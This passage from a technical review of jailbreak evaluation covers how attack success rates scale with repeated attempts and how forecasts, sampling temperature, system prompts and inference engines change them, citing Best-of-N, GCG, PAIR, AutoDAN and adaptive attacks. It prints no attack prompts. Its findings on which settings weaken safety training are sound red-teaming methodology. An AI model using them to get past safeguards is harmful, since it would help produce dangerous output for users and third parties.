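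The example in the discussion of sample size has a mean p of 20% and a between-request variance of 0.08, which corresponds to α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. Its ASR@100 is 66% and its ASR@10,000 is 86%. The rise is slow because, with α = 0.2, halving the failure rate takes 32 times as many attempts. If every request had p = 20%, 20 attempts would be enough to reach an ASR of 99%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0, not just a Beta, produces a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, only such distributions do. This explains an exception in the Best-of-N data, where the ASR of Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the budget, so there was no group with almost no chance of success to slow the rise in the average.

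The exponent therefore depends on the choice of requests as well as on the attack and the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty and partly because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. The differences in difficulty seem real. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

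### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

An evaluator who has stored M attempts at each request can estimate ASR@N for any N up to M without running anything more. If k of the M attempts at a request succeeded, a random selection of N of them contains no success with probability C(M − k, N) / C(M, N). The estimate is therefore

ASR@N = average over requests of [1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)]

The fraction is zero if there are fewer than N failures to choose from. The estimator comes from tests of code generation, where the same quantity is called pass@k. It is correct on average. With 100 stored attempts and one success, the estimate is 10% for N = 10 and 50% for N = 50.

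Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the estimator needs at least N attempts per request, and calculate its noise. When N equals the number of stored attempts, the estimate for a single request can only be 0 or 1. For a request with p = 1% and 100 stored attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100. Storing 1,000 attempts reduces the error at N = 100 to about 12 points. Averaging over many requests also reduces the error. But an evaluator who wants a stable ASR@100 should store more than 100 attempts per request.

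Substituting k/M, the fraction of attempts that succeeded, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives an estimate for any N, but the estimate is too low on average, and the error is worst for hard requests. For example, a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The estimate is then 0% for every N, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

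As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, M attempts per request show how many requests have a success probability below about 1/M, but not where they lie in that range. Changing the formula cannot recover this information. For example, if three requests have success probabilities of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero, all three will most likely have no successes after 100 attempts each. After 10,000 attempts each, the first will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, the second will have done so with a probability of 63%, and the third will still have no successes. Any forecast for N attempts, where N is far above M, therefore needs an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed near zero.

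### Forecasts from small runs

Hughes and colleagues forecast ASR by fitting a straight line to the logarithms and extending it. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the text ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, while the estimates of ASR@10 and ASR@100 come from the same attempts and have very different variances. A power law may also hold only at large N, in which case a line fitted at small N has the wrong slope. When they tested the method on small budgets, it often predicted success rates above 100%. They instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes. They give the next attempt to whichever request has the fewest successes so far, because further attempts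 at a request that has already succeeded several times add almost nothing to a forecast for large N. Their predictions came closest to the true rates on jailbreak, mathematics and programming data, each with 10,000 real attempts per request for comparison.

SABER, a method published in early 2026, also fits a Beta distribution to the counts, and then starts its forecast from the ASR measured with n attempts per request:

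predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3, the failure rate falls from 40% to 20% at N = 1,000, so the predicted ASR is 80%. (The paper remarks at one point that a small α means fast growth. Its own formula implies the opposite.)

The test of SABER covered 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses k/M. SABER's largest error was about 6 points. With data from only 40 requests, its average error was 2.9 points. This accuracy is good enough for most purposes, but the test covered only a tenfold increase in attempts.

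The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can depend on N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had a lower one-shot ASR than ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes the added text. By N = 15, random changes had the higher ASR, and at N = 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Two papers could therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders and both be correct if they allowed different numbers of attempts.

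### Prompt variants and repeated responses

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, each attempt combines a new variant of the prompt with a new random response. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the number of variants, N, from the number of responses drawn for each variant, R. The same total number of responses can give different success rates depending on the choice of N and R.

Suppose that half of a request's variants never work and the other half succeed 20% of the time. Ten responses to a single variant have a 45% chance of including at least one success, because the variant may be one that never works. Ten variants with one response each have a 65% chance. When each variant gets one response, the chance depends only on the average success rate across variants, but when each gets several, it also depends on how much the variants differ.

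Biroli's trap model treats a refusal as a barrier that the response has to cross, by analogy with particles escaping from a trap:

p = exp(−A − H/T), with a maximum of 1

T is the temperature, A is a barrier specific to the request, and H is an extra barrier that changes at random with each variant. A follows a bell curve across requests, while H follows an exponential distribution whose rate differs between requests. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of each kind of barrier, and the correlation between them.

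Biroli fitted the trap model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on 400 AdvBench requests with 100 variants and 300 responses to each. Biroli made most of the variants by adding random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, and used character changes as a check. With five fitted numbers, the trap model reproduced the measured rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every request separately took 800 numbers and reduced the error to 3.4 points.

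In this model, extra responses and extra variants are equally useful at first. For a typical request, extra responses become less useful once R reaches about e^A, which is between 2 and 15 for the four safety-trained models, based on the fitted averages. A study that reports "100 attempts" should therefore state how many were new variants.

The trap model also predicts the effect of temperature, because only H is divided by T. For a variant with A = 2 and p = 1% at T = 1, it predicts a p of about 0.07% at T = 0.5. If T divided the whole barrier, the prediction would be 0.01%. Biroli checked four temperatures not used in the fit, and the error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller with A kept separate.

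### Which law holds at large N

The trap model and SABER make different predictions for the hardest requests. With one response per variant, the trap model implies that success probabilities are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with success probabilities very close to zero than a Beta distribution does. The failure rate therefore falls with an exponent that increases with N instead of staying fixed. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at several hundred attempts.

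Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose yet another law. They assume that the chance of a safe answer has an upper limit across requests, e^(−μ), and that the share of requests near this limit follows a power law with exponent ν. The failure rate at large N is then proportional to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success, the exponential factor dominates. They found this second pattern using GCG on Llama 3.2 3B, where even the safest requests got an unsafe answer about 10% of the time. Without an attack, the upper limit on the chance of a safe answer was 1. For a stronger commercial model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They also derive both cases from a model of magnetic materials, in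 which a stronger attack corresponds to a stronger magnetic field.

All three laws can give the same results for a small run and still produce very different forecasts. In the following calculation, they have the same ASR and the same rate of growth at N = 100.

| Assumption about hard requests | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution, fixed exponent of 0.3 | 50% | 75% | 87% |
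| Log-normal distribution | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| No request has a p below 0.1% | 50% | 87% | >99.9% |

Biroli argues that the exponential pattern comes from the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the others have almost certainly succeeded, only that one still contributes to the failure rate, and the probability that every attempt at a single request fails decreases exponentially with the number of attempts. To test this explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests. The curves turned exponential later in larger subsets, as expected. If the chance of success per attempt had a true minimum across all requests of this kind, larger sets would not keep delaying the change.

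This argument is convincing for Biroli's data, but it does not prove that a minimum never exists. Halder and colleagues studied stronger attacks, which may well raise the success probability of every request. A benchmark cannot show whether a minimum exists either, because even if 400 requests all have a p above 10%, up to about 0.7% of similar requests could still be below 10%. Either way, the exponential law is correct at very large N for a benchmark's fixed set of requests, as long as every request has some chance of success.

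The evidence against a fixed exponent is stronger. Biroli fitted the trap model and the Beta distribution to runs of up to 100 variants and used them to predict the failure rate at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the trap model was wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta distribution by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, and some forecasts by Hughes and colleagues underestimated the highest success rates, which also counts against a fixed exponent.

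The practical difference is often small. On the smaller Qwen model, the two laws were equally accurate until the failure rate fell below 0.1%, where even a twofold difference in the failure rate hardly changes the ASR. That result also relied on a lenient judge. When people checked a sample of the responses it had marked as harmful, they agreed with only 14%. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. With a failure rate of about 10%, the Beta distribution's errors would be roughly 3 to 10 points of ASR, enough to matter in a comparison. It seems reasonable to trust a SABER forecast over a tenfold increase in attempts and to treat it as a probable underestimate beyond that.

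### Forecasts for new queries

A company that runs a model for the public receives an enormous number of different queries, most of them only once, and wants to know whether any will produce a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small sample of queries.

One forecasting method estimates each sampled query's success probability p and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger n.

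When 900 queries were used to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is much less precise than SABER's 1.66 points, but the task is harder, since the probabilities are often tiny and the largest depends partly on luck. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. A smaller test counted any response containing a key piece of information, and correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

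Forecasts of ASR@N at large N depend on the requests that are hardest to jailbreak, while forecasts of the risk from many new queries depend mainly on the easiest ones. If 999 requests never succeed and one succeeds half the time, ASR@N can never exceed 0.1%, but sending each request once has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. A low ASR@10,000 on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous query among millions.

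Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries resemble the sample. An attacker who changes tactics in response to refusals would break this assumption. SABER's forecasts have the same weakness, because α can change with the set of requests.

### One attempt counted a hundred times

All the formulas for ASR@N assume that the N attempts are separate. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that this assumption did not hold for one of its own attacks. The attack used a fixed template, so each request produced the same prompt every time, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The hundred attempts at each request were therefore one attempt repeated, apart from small differences caused by batching.

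If all 100 responses to a request get the same verdict, ASR@100 equals the one-shot ASR, and the model may look far more resistant to repeated attempts than it is. The estimator still returns a number in this case, and reading the stored responses one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each was a genuine output of the model. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran all the experiments.

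They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over the requests. After the repair, this share was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low share is worth a closer look, but it is not always an error, since a filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time.

A high share of distinct responses is weaker evidence that the attempts are separate. Batching can change a few words late in a long answer, which makes the responses distinct without changing whether the model complies or refuses. Checking the settings also helps, because at least one of the prompt, the random seed or the defense has to vary, and a new seed has no effect at temperature 0. Best-of-N jailbreaking meets this requirement even at temperature 0 because it changes the prompt with every attempt. When Hughes and colleagues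 repeated their text experiments at that setting, the ASR fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

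## Experiments that change temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature can make a model more or less likely to comply, depending on which answer it already favors. In the earlier two-token example, where the refusal token scores 3 points above the compliant token, the compliant token's probability rises from 0.2% at T = 0.5 to 18% at T = 2. If the compliant token scores 3 points higher instead, its probability falls from 99.8% at T = 0.5 to 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2.

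Truncation favors the more likely answer. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes the compliant opening in the first case and the refusal in the second. At T = 2, the more likely token has only 82% of the probability, so the same top-p keeps both tokens if the engine applies temperature before top-p. Someone who knows a study's top-p but not its temperature can't tell whether truncation removed the less likely token.

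A set of harmful requests usually contains both kinds. Suppose a model leans towards complying with 20% of the requests and towards refusing the other 80%, always by 3 points:

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ASR | 20% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 29% | 93% | >99.9% |

Up to T = 1, the one-shot ASR hardly changes, because each refused request gains only a few percentage points in success probability and the other requests lose a few. The small gains matter more over 49 attempts, where a request with a 4.7% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 91% of the time.

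The effect of temperature also depends on the size of the lead. If one token leads by 8 points, the other has a probability of 0.03% at T = 1 and only 1.8% at T = 2, so temperature has almost no effect on a single attempt, whichever token leads.

### Keeping the best of many settings

Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported an early experiment on sampling settings in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They attacked open models by varying temperature, top-k and top-p. As Chouldechova and colleagues describe it, Huang's team drew eight responses to each request at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 responses to each request, and a separate classifier decided whether that response counted as a success.

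Huang's team measured an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. But their method made 392 attempts per request, while GCG got only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the number of attempts could account for most of the 89%.

Keeping the best result for each request makes the settings look important even when they have no effect. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of success at every one of the 49 settings. Sampling one response at each setting gives a 63% chance of at least one success. The successful setting will seem to make the model more vulnerable, although it was no better than the other 48.

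### One response or the best of 49

To separate the two explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses to each request at every setting. They used the same 100 harmful requests and the same 49 settings, which had temperatures up to 1, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. This produced about 250,000 responses per model, enough to estimate each request's success probability at each setting.

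For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% at nearly every setting and rose only at the highest temperatures. ASR@49, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts, increased with temperature, top-k and top-p. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. The average barely changed, but the requests that gained a slight chance now succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, which raised ASR@49.

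Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings don't raise the ASR by themselves, and that the rise comes from combining highly random settings with a rule that counts the best of many responses. This fits the results for the 13-billion-parameter model well. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so it doesn't always stay flat as temperature changes.

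Chouldechova and colleagues then compared published jailbreaks with simply repeating the unmodified requests. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests. It counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests scored 31% and the best jailbreak 88%, with most of the others below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at temperature 2, they measured an ASR of 83%.

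That figure probably overstates how much harmful help the model gave. The two studies used different judges, and if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, 39% of requests would show at least one apparent success after 50 attempts even if every response failed. Many of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The criticism of the original comparison still holds, because an attack given 50 attempts should be compared with the plain request given 50 attempts at the same temperature.

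### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a difference between two success rates supports a claim about safety or attack strength only if it meets two conditions. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that reports survival after two years for a new treatment but after three years for the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison fair. Similarly, testing more requests would not make a success rate based on 392 attempts per request comparable with one based on a single attempt.

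The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each measured rate must be a good estimate of the quantity it stands for. Validity depends mainly on the requests and the judge, but a very high temperature can also reduce it by producing garbled text, which some judges mistake for compliance. Huang's team noticed that their classifier counted responses as compliant when they consisted only of end markers or markers for unknown words, and filtered those responses out.

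Suppose the true one-shot ASR is 20% at both a low and a high temperature, and the judge catches every real success. If it wrongly passes 2% of failures at the low temperature and 15% at the high one, the measured rates will be 22% and 32%. Using the same requests, attempts and judge in both runs does not prevent this error. An evaluator comparing temperatures has to check the judge's errors separately at each one.

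### Verdicts that change with the seed

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four newer models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, in their original wording. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Larsen turned off top-k and top-p sampling and used no system prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

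Larsen's stability index is the share of responses to a request that get the most common label. It ranges from one third, when the three labels are equally common, to 1, when all responses get the same label. The average index over the models, calculated separately for each temperature, fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

The flip rate is easier to interpret. It is the percentage of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label:

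| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Even greedy decoding produced flips, partly because of small numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge sometimes labeled identical responses differently.

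Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, so more flips do not mean a higher ASR. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as compliance. Another possible reason, illustrated by the reversed two-token example, is that more random sampling makes refusals more frequent on requests the model usually answers.

Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once. This falls to 11.4% if partial compliance is counted as refusal, and to 17.8% if it is counted as full compliance. A study that reports only successes and failures will therefore show fewer flips than the table suggests.

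The flip rate rises with the number of seeds, just as ASR@N rises with the number of attempts. A request that gets an unusual label 5% of the time will show a flip in 23% of tests with five seeds and in 64% of tests with 20. The results also depend on the choice of requests. Of the 112 requests Larsen classified as copyright-related, 89% had an index below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A study without copyright requests would probably make the model look more stable.

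Larsen recommends collecting more responses per request at higher temperatures, because a single response then matches the majority label of all five responses less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three responses matched it 94.8% of the time at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the response being checked is one of the five that determine the majority.

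This advice makes sense for deciding whether a model usually refuses a particular request, but not for measuring an ASR. If every request has a 30% chance of success, a single response to each gives an ASR of 30% on average. Taking the majority of five responses would give 16%, because most requests would fail at least three times. An evaluator with several responses per request should average the verdicts, rather than take the majority, to get the one-shot ASR.

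### Why studies of temperature disagree

Several other experiments changed the temperature during real attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on Llama 2 7B. One was the adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses the target model's token probabilities to improve text added to the prompt. Without a system prompt, its ASR was 2% at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. PAIR, another of the three attacks, showed no clear trend with temperature.

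In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They set the target model's temperature to 0, 0.5 and 1 when testing the finished jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that papers do not need to report this temperature.

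Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, found only marginal effects between temperature 0 and 1.6 for strong attacks on reasoning models.

| | Inputs | Requests | What counts as success | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Unmodified requests, Llama 2 13B | 100 | One response | About 20% throughout, higher only at the top |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | The same | 100 | Any of 49 responses | Large rise |
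| Larsen | Unmodified requests, four models | 876 | One response | Full compliance lowest at T = 1 |
| Park and colleagues | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 7B | 50 | One response | From 2% to 20% |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Four attacks, five models | 10 | All of up to 10 evaluations | Up to 18 points in either direction |

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of attack. When an attack brings a model close to complying without making compliance the most likely answer, greedy decoding shows almost no successes and random sampling shows some. Park and colleagues' result appears to fit this pattern. They suggest that the attack, which was run at temperature 1 in its original paper, relies partly on random sampling.

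Temperature can have little effect once an attack has pushed most requests well past that point, which probably explains why Chen and colleagues found only marginal effects. Monteuuis and colleagues also started with effective prompts, which had already succeeded during the search. A higher temperature can easily make such prompts less reliable.

The effect of random sampling depends on the target model, even when the attack is the same. In the Best-of-N experiments by Hughes and colleagues, random sampling made almost no difference on Claude 3 Opus but a large difference on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

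The counting rule explains the difference between the two rows for Chouldechova and colleagues, which use the same model and requests. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, which tends to help the attacker when one success out of many attempts is enough and hurt the attacker when every attempt must succeed. For example, a prompt that works on 90% of attempts would succeed on ten independent attempts in a row only 35% of the time.

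Sample size explains some of the rest. The main text of Monteuuis and colleagues mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts, so one changed verdict shifts a single run's success rate by 10 percentage points. (Their confidence intervals are based on 1,000 prompts, which can't be right for a subset of JailbreakBench, because it has only 100 harmful requests.) With ten prompts and five seeds, each rate comes from 50 results, and the standard error of the difference between two rates is roughly 7 to 10 points if the results are independent. The largest of many differences could easily reach 18 points by chance. A real effect of 10 points could also go unnoticed, so the data do not support their advice to leave the temperature out.

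The rise from 2% to 20% is a change from 1 success in 50 to 10 in 50. Because the requests were the same, McNemar's test applies. The totals don't show whether the 1 successful request is also among the 10, but the probability of such an uneven split by chance is about 0.4% if it is and 1.2% if it isn't. The increase is therefore very probably real for this attack and model, though its size remains uncertain.

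### Response length

Unlike temperature, the limit on response length doesn't change which tokens the model picks, only where the answer stops. Even so, Mazeika and colleagues measured lower jailbreak success rates for longer answers when they judged the answers by searching for phrases.

This result could arise because lists of refusal phrases include ordinary ones. Park and colleagues' list, for example, includes "I'm just" and "As an", which can easily appear in a story or an explanation. If each 100 tokens of a harmful answer had a 5% chance of containing such a phrase, a search for these phrases would count a 100-token answer as a successful jailbreak 95% of the time and a 500-token answer 77% of the time, although the longer answer would be no less harmful.

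If the judge evaluates the content of a response, a short token limit is more likely to lower the ASR than raise it. Some models give a warning or restate the question before they comply, so the 150-token limit in JailbreakBench may cut off the harmful part. A short limit can also raise the ASR if it cuts off a response that starts helpfully before the model refuses.

The token limit matters more for reasoning models, since they may write hundreds of tokens before the answer starts. Larsen used the same 512-token limit as HarmBench and each model's default chat template. Qwen3's default template turns on its reasoning mode, so some of its responses may have been cut off before the answer. This might be one reason Qwen3 had the highest refusal rate of the four models, at 92.5%, but the study did not test this. Chen and colleagues judged only the final answers, which avoids scoring a model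 on a plan that it then rejects, but this works only if the limit leaves room for the final answer.

Length is also the easiest of these settings to study. A model generates text from left to right, so the first 150 tokens of a long response are exactly what a 150-token limit would have produced. An evaluator can therefore generate long responses once, cut the saved text at 150, 512 and 2,000 tokens, and judge each version, whereas changing the temperature requires a new run.

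### System prompts

A system prompt changes the model's input rather than the sampling, but it is part of the same configuration and can have a much larger effect than temperature. In their main experiment, Park and colleagues held the temperature at 0 and added ordinary system prompts unrelated to safety. Five of these prompts described a personality, such as a conscientious or anxious one. The researchers created each attack without a system prompt and sent the same text to seven models under every condition.

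The adaptive attack's success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% without a system prompt to 58% with the conscientious personality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AutoDAN attack had an ASR of 54%, which dropped to 2% with the agreeable personality. Harmful requests without an attack never succeeded under any condition.

Park and colleagues emphasize that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher ASR than no system prompt. But if only noise separated the six conditions, at least one personality would still beat no system prompt about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The very large shifts are better evidence that the system prompt matters. The shift on Llama 2 7B also appeared on the full AdvBench set of 520 requests, where the ASR rose from 1.5% to 54%.

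That effect did not appear on two other sets of requests. The same attack never succeeded against Llama 2 7B on JailbreakBench or on the requests that Huang's team had used, with or without a personality. Those two tests used a phrase search instead of GPT-4 to judge responses, but phrase searches usually count too many responses as successful, so the change of judge is unlikely to explain the zero success rate.

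Practical role descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 from a public collection, including an English tutor, a data analyst and a creative writing coach. With these as system prompts, the adaptive attack's ASR on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with 2% without a system prompt. On Llama 2 13B, it ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% without one. The writing coach gave the highest ASR on the 7B model, while a philosophy tutor gave the highest on the 13B model, so it is hard to guess in advance which role will weaken a model.

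The prompt's wording also affects ASR, though its meaning seems to matter more. Ten paraphrases of the agreeable personality prompt gave an average ASR of 18% on the larger model, compared with 6% for the original wording. The five personalities still ranked in the same order from strongest to weakest effect.

The effect of the system prompt depends on the temperature. For the adaptive attack, the differences between system prompts were largest at temperature 0 and shrank as the temperature rose, while for AutoDAN they were small at temperature 0 and grew. A study that varies one setting and fixes the other may therefore find an effect that would be much larger or smaller at a different value of the fixed setting.

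### Greedy decoding or deployment settings

Beyer and colleagues report that greedy decoding is the dominant choice in jailbreak research, and both HarmBench and JailbreakBench prescribe it. It needs only one response per request, and another team can repeat it without matching a random seed. It also makes paired comparisons cleaner, because random sampling can't create a difference between two attacks that each get one greedy response.

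The main objection to testing with greedy decoding is that most people don't use models this way. Beyer and colleagues argue that greedy tests make models look safer than they are, because a model that refuses in such a test may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under realistic sampling. Greedy tests can also overstate the risk, since a jailbreak prompt that works in them may be unreliable under random sampling.

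*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for harmful responses whose likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold, instead of checking only the most likely response. The search found far more jailbreaks than greedy decoding had on the same attack prompts. For some prompts, it found no jailbreak under the default sampling settings but found one under other settings, which suggests that safety training had overfitted to one way of sampling.

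These results show that greedy decoding misses some harmful responses, but not how often a user would see one. The study's comparison with greedy decoding used a threshold of 10⁻⁴, at which a response can count as a jailbreak even if it would hardly ever appear in a single attempt. The results are therefore useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker, but of little use for estimating the one-shot ASR.

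The same distinction applies to the advice to draw several responses. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that testing a single output underestimates vulnerability, because more harmful behavior appears as the number of responses grows. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) likewise considers one response too unreliable for judging an attack prompt and combines the scores of several. A single response per request does underestimate the chance of at least one success in many attempts, but it gives a noisy, unbiased estimate of the one-shot ASR.

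Switching from greedy decoding to the deployment temperature is therefore not enough to find rare failures. The language-model judge that Nguyen and colleagues used found no successes when Llama 2 answered each of the 50 unmodified requests once, but the ASR was 50% after 100 attempts per request at the same temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping greedy decoding as a control while testing mainly at realistic settings. That seems right for a model behind a company's service, where the operator chooses the system prompt and often the temperature. The evaluator can draw several responses per request at realistic settings and report both the one-shot ASR and ASR@N from the same data. A greedy run takes little extra compute and helps others check that they have set up the same model.

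An attacker using a model with public weights can choose the temperature, truncation and system prompt, and can retry without limit. For such a model, the highest ASR over a range of settings is a reasonable measure of risk, as long as the evaluator reports the number of settings and attempts and tests the unmodified requests with the same number of each.

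## Experiments that change the inference engine

Two inference engines can give different answers from the same model, prompt and temperature. Each engine has its own settings, which may change the prompt or the token scores without the evaluator noticing. Each engine also does the arithmetic in a different order, so it rounds the scores slightly differently. An unnoticed setting tends to push a success rate in one direction, while rounding mostly changes borderline outcomes, in either direction.

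### Six engines with the same weights

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Transformers, which they used as the reference. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including two reasoning models.

Pape and colleagues kept everything else the same. All engines used greedy decoding and the 16-bit number format FP16, ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and processed one request at a time. The researchers filled in the chat template themselves and sent every engine the finished text. They repeated each configuration with 12 random seeds.

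The main experiment used four ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions). A smaller test measured ASR on JailbreakBench for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. The table shows results for these two.

| | Transformers | llama.cpp | SGLang | vLLM | LMDeploy | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
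| GSM8K accuracy, Llama | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K accuracy, DeepSeek | 78.5% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| JailbreakBench ASR, Llama | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakBench ASR, DeepSeek | 48.9% | 48.2% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 47.3% | 42.9% |

The largest spread on an ordinary benchmark was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek on GSM8K. Ollama and LMDeploy account for almost all of it, since the other four engines were within 0.3 points of one another. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the spread was below 6 points. On JailbreakBench, DeepSeek's ASR varied by 8.9 points across engines, while Llama's was the same in every engine.

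Overall scores do not reflect all the differences between engines. On GSM8K, DeepSeek gave different final answers in Ollama and Transformers on 27% of the problems, although its accuracy differed by only 16.6 percentage points. On GPQA, its responses averaged over 9,000 fewer tokens in Ollama than in Transformers.

The ranking of the five models changed in only one case, when two models with GPQA scores 2.5 points apart in Transformers swapped places. Two attacks of similar strength could presumably also swap places if one team tested them in vLLM and another in Ollama.

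### Start tokens and repetition penalties

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and reran GSM8K and GPQA. Two hidden settings had the largest effects on GSM8K.

One was an extra start token. Many models expect a special marker at the beginning of the text, and their chat templates usually include it. Ollama added another, so the model apparently saw two. Removing the extra one raised accuracy on GSM8K by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 for DeepSeek. LMDeploy also added an extra start token, but only for DeepSeek, where removing it raised accuracy by 4.7 points.

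Whether a prompt gets two start tokens can depend on how the evaluator sends it. According to a 2025 copy of the llama.cpp server's README kept by Debian Linux, the server adds a start token if the prompt begins with text and the model file's settings require one. It adds none if the prompt is a list of token numbers. An evaluator who fills in a template that already contains a start token, then sends the result as text, can therefore end up with two and see no error message.

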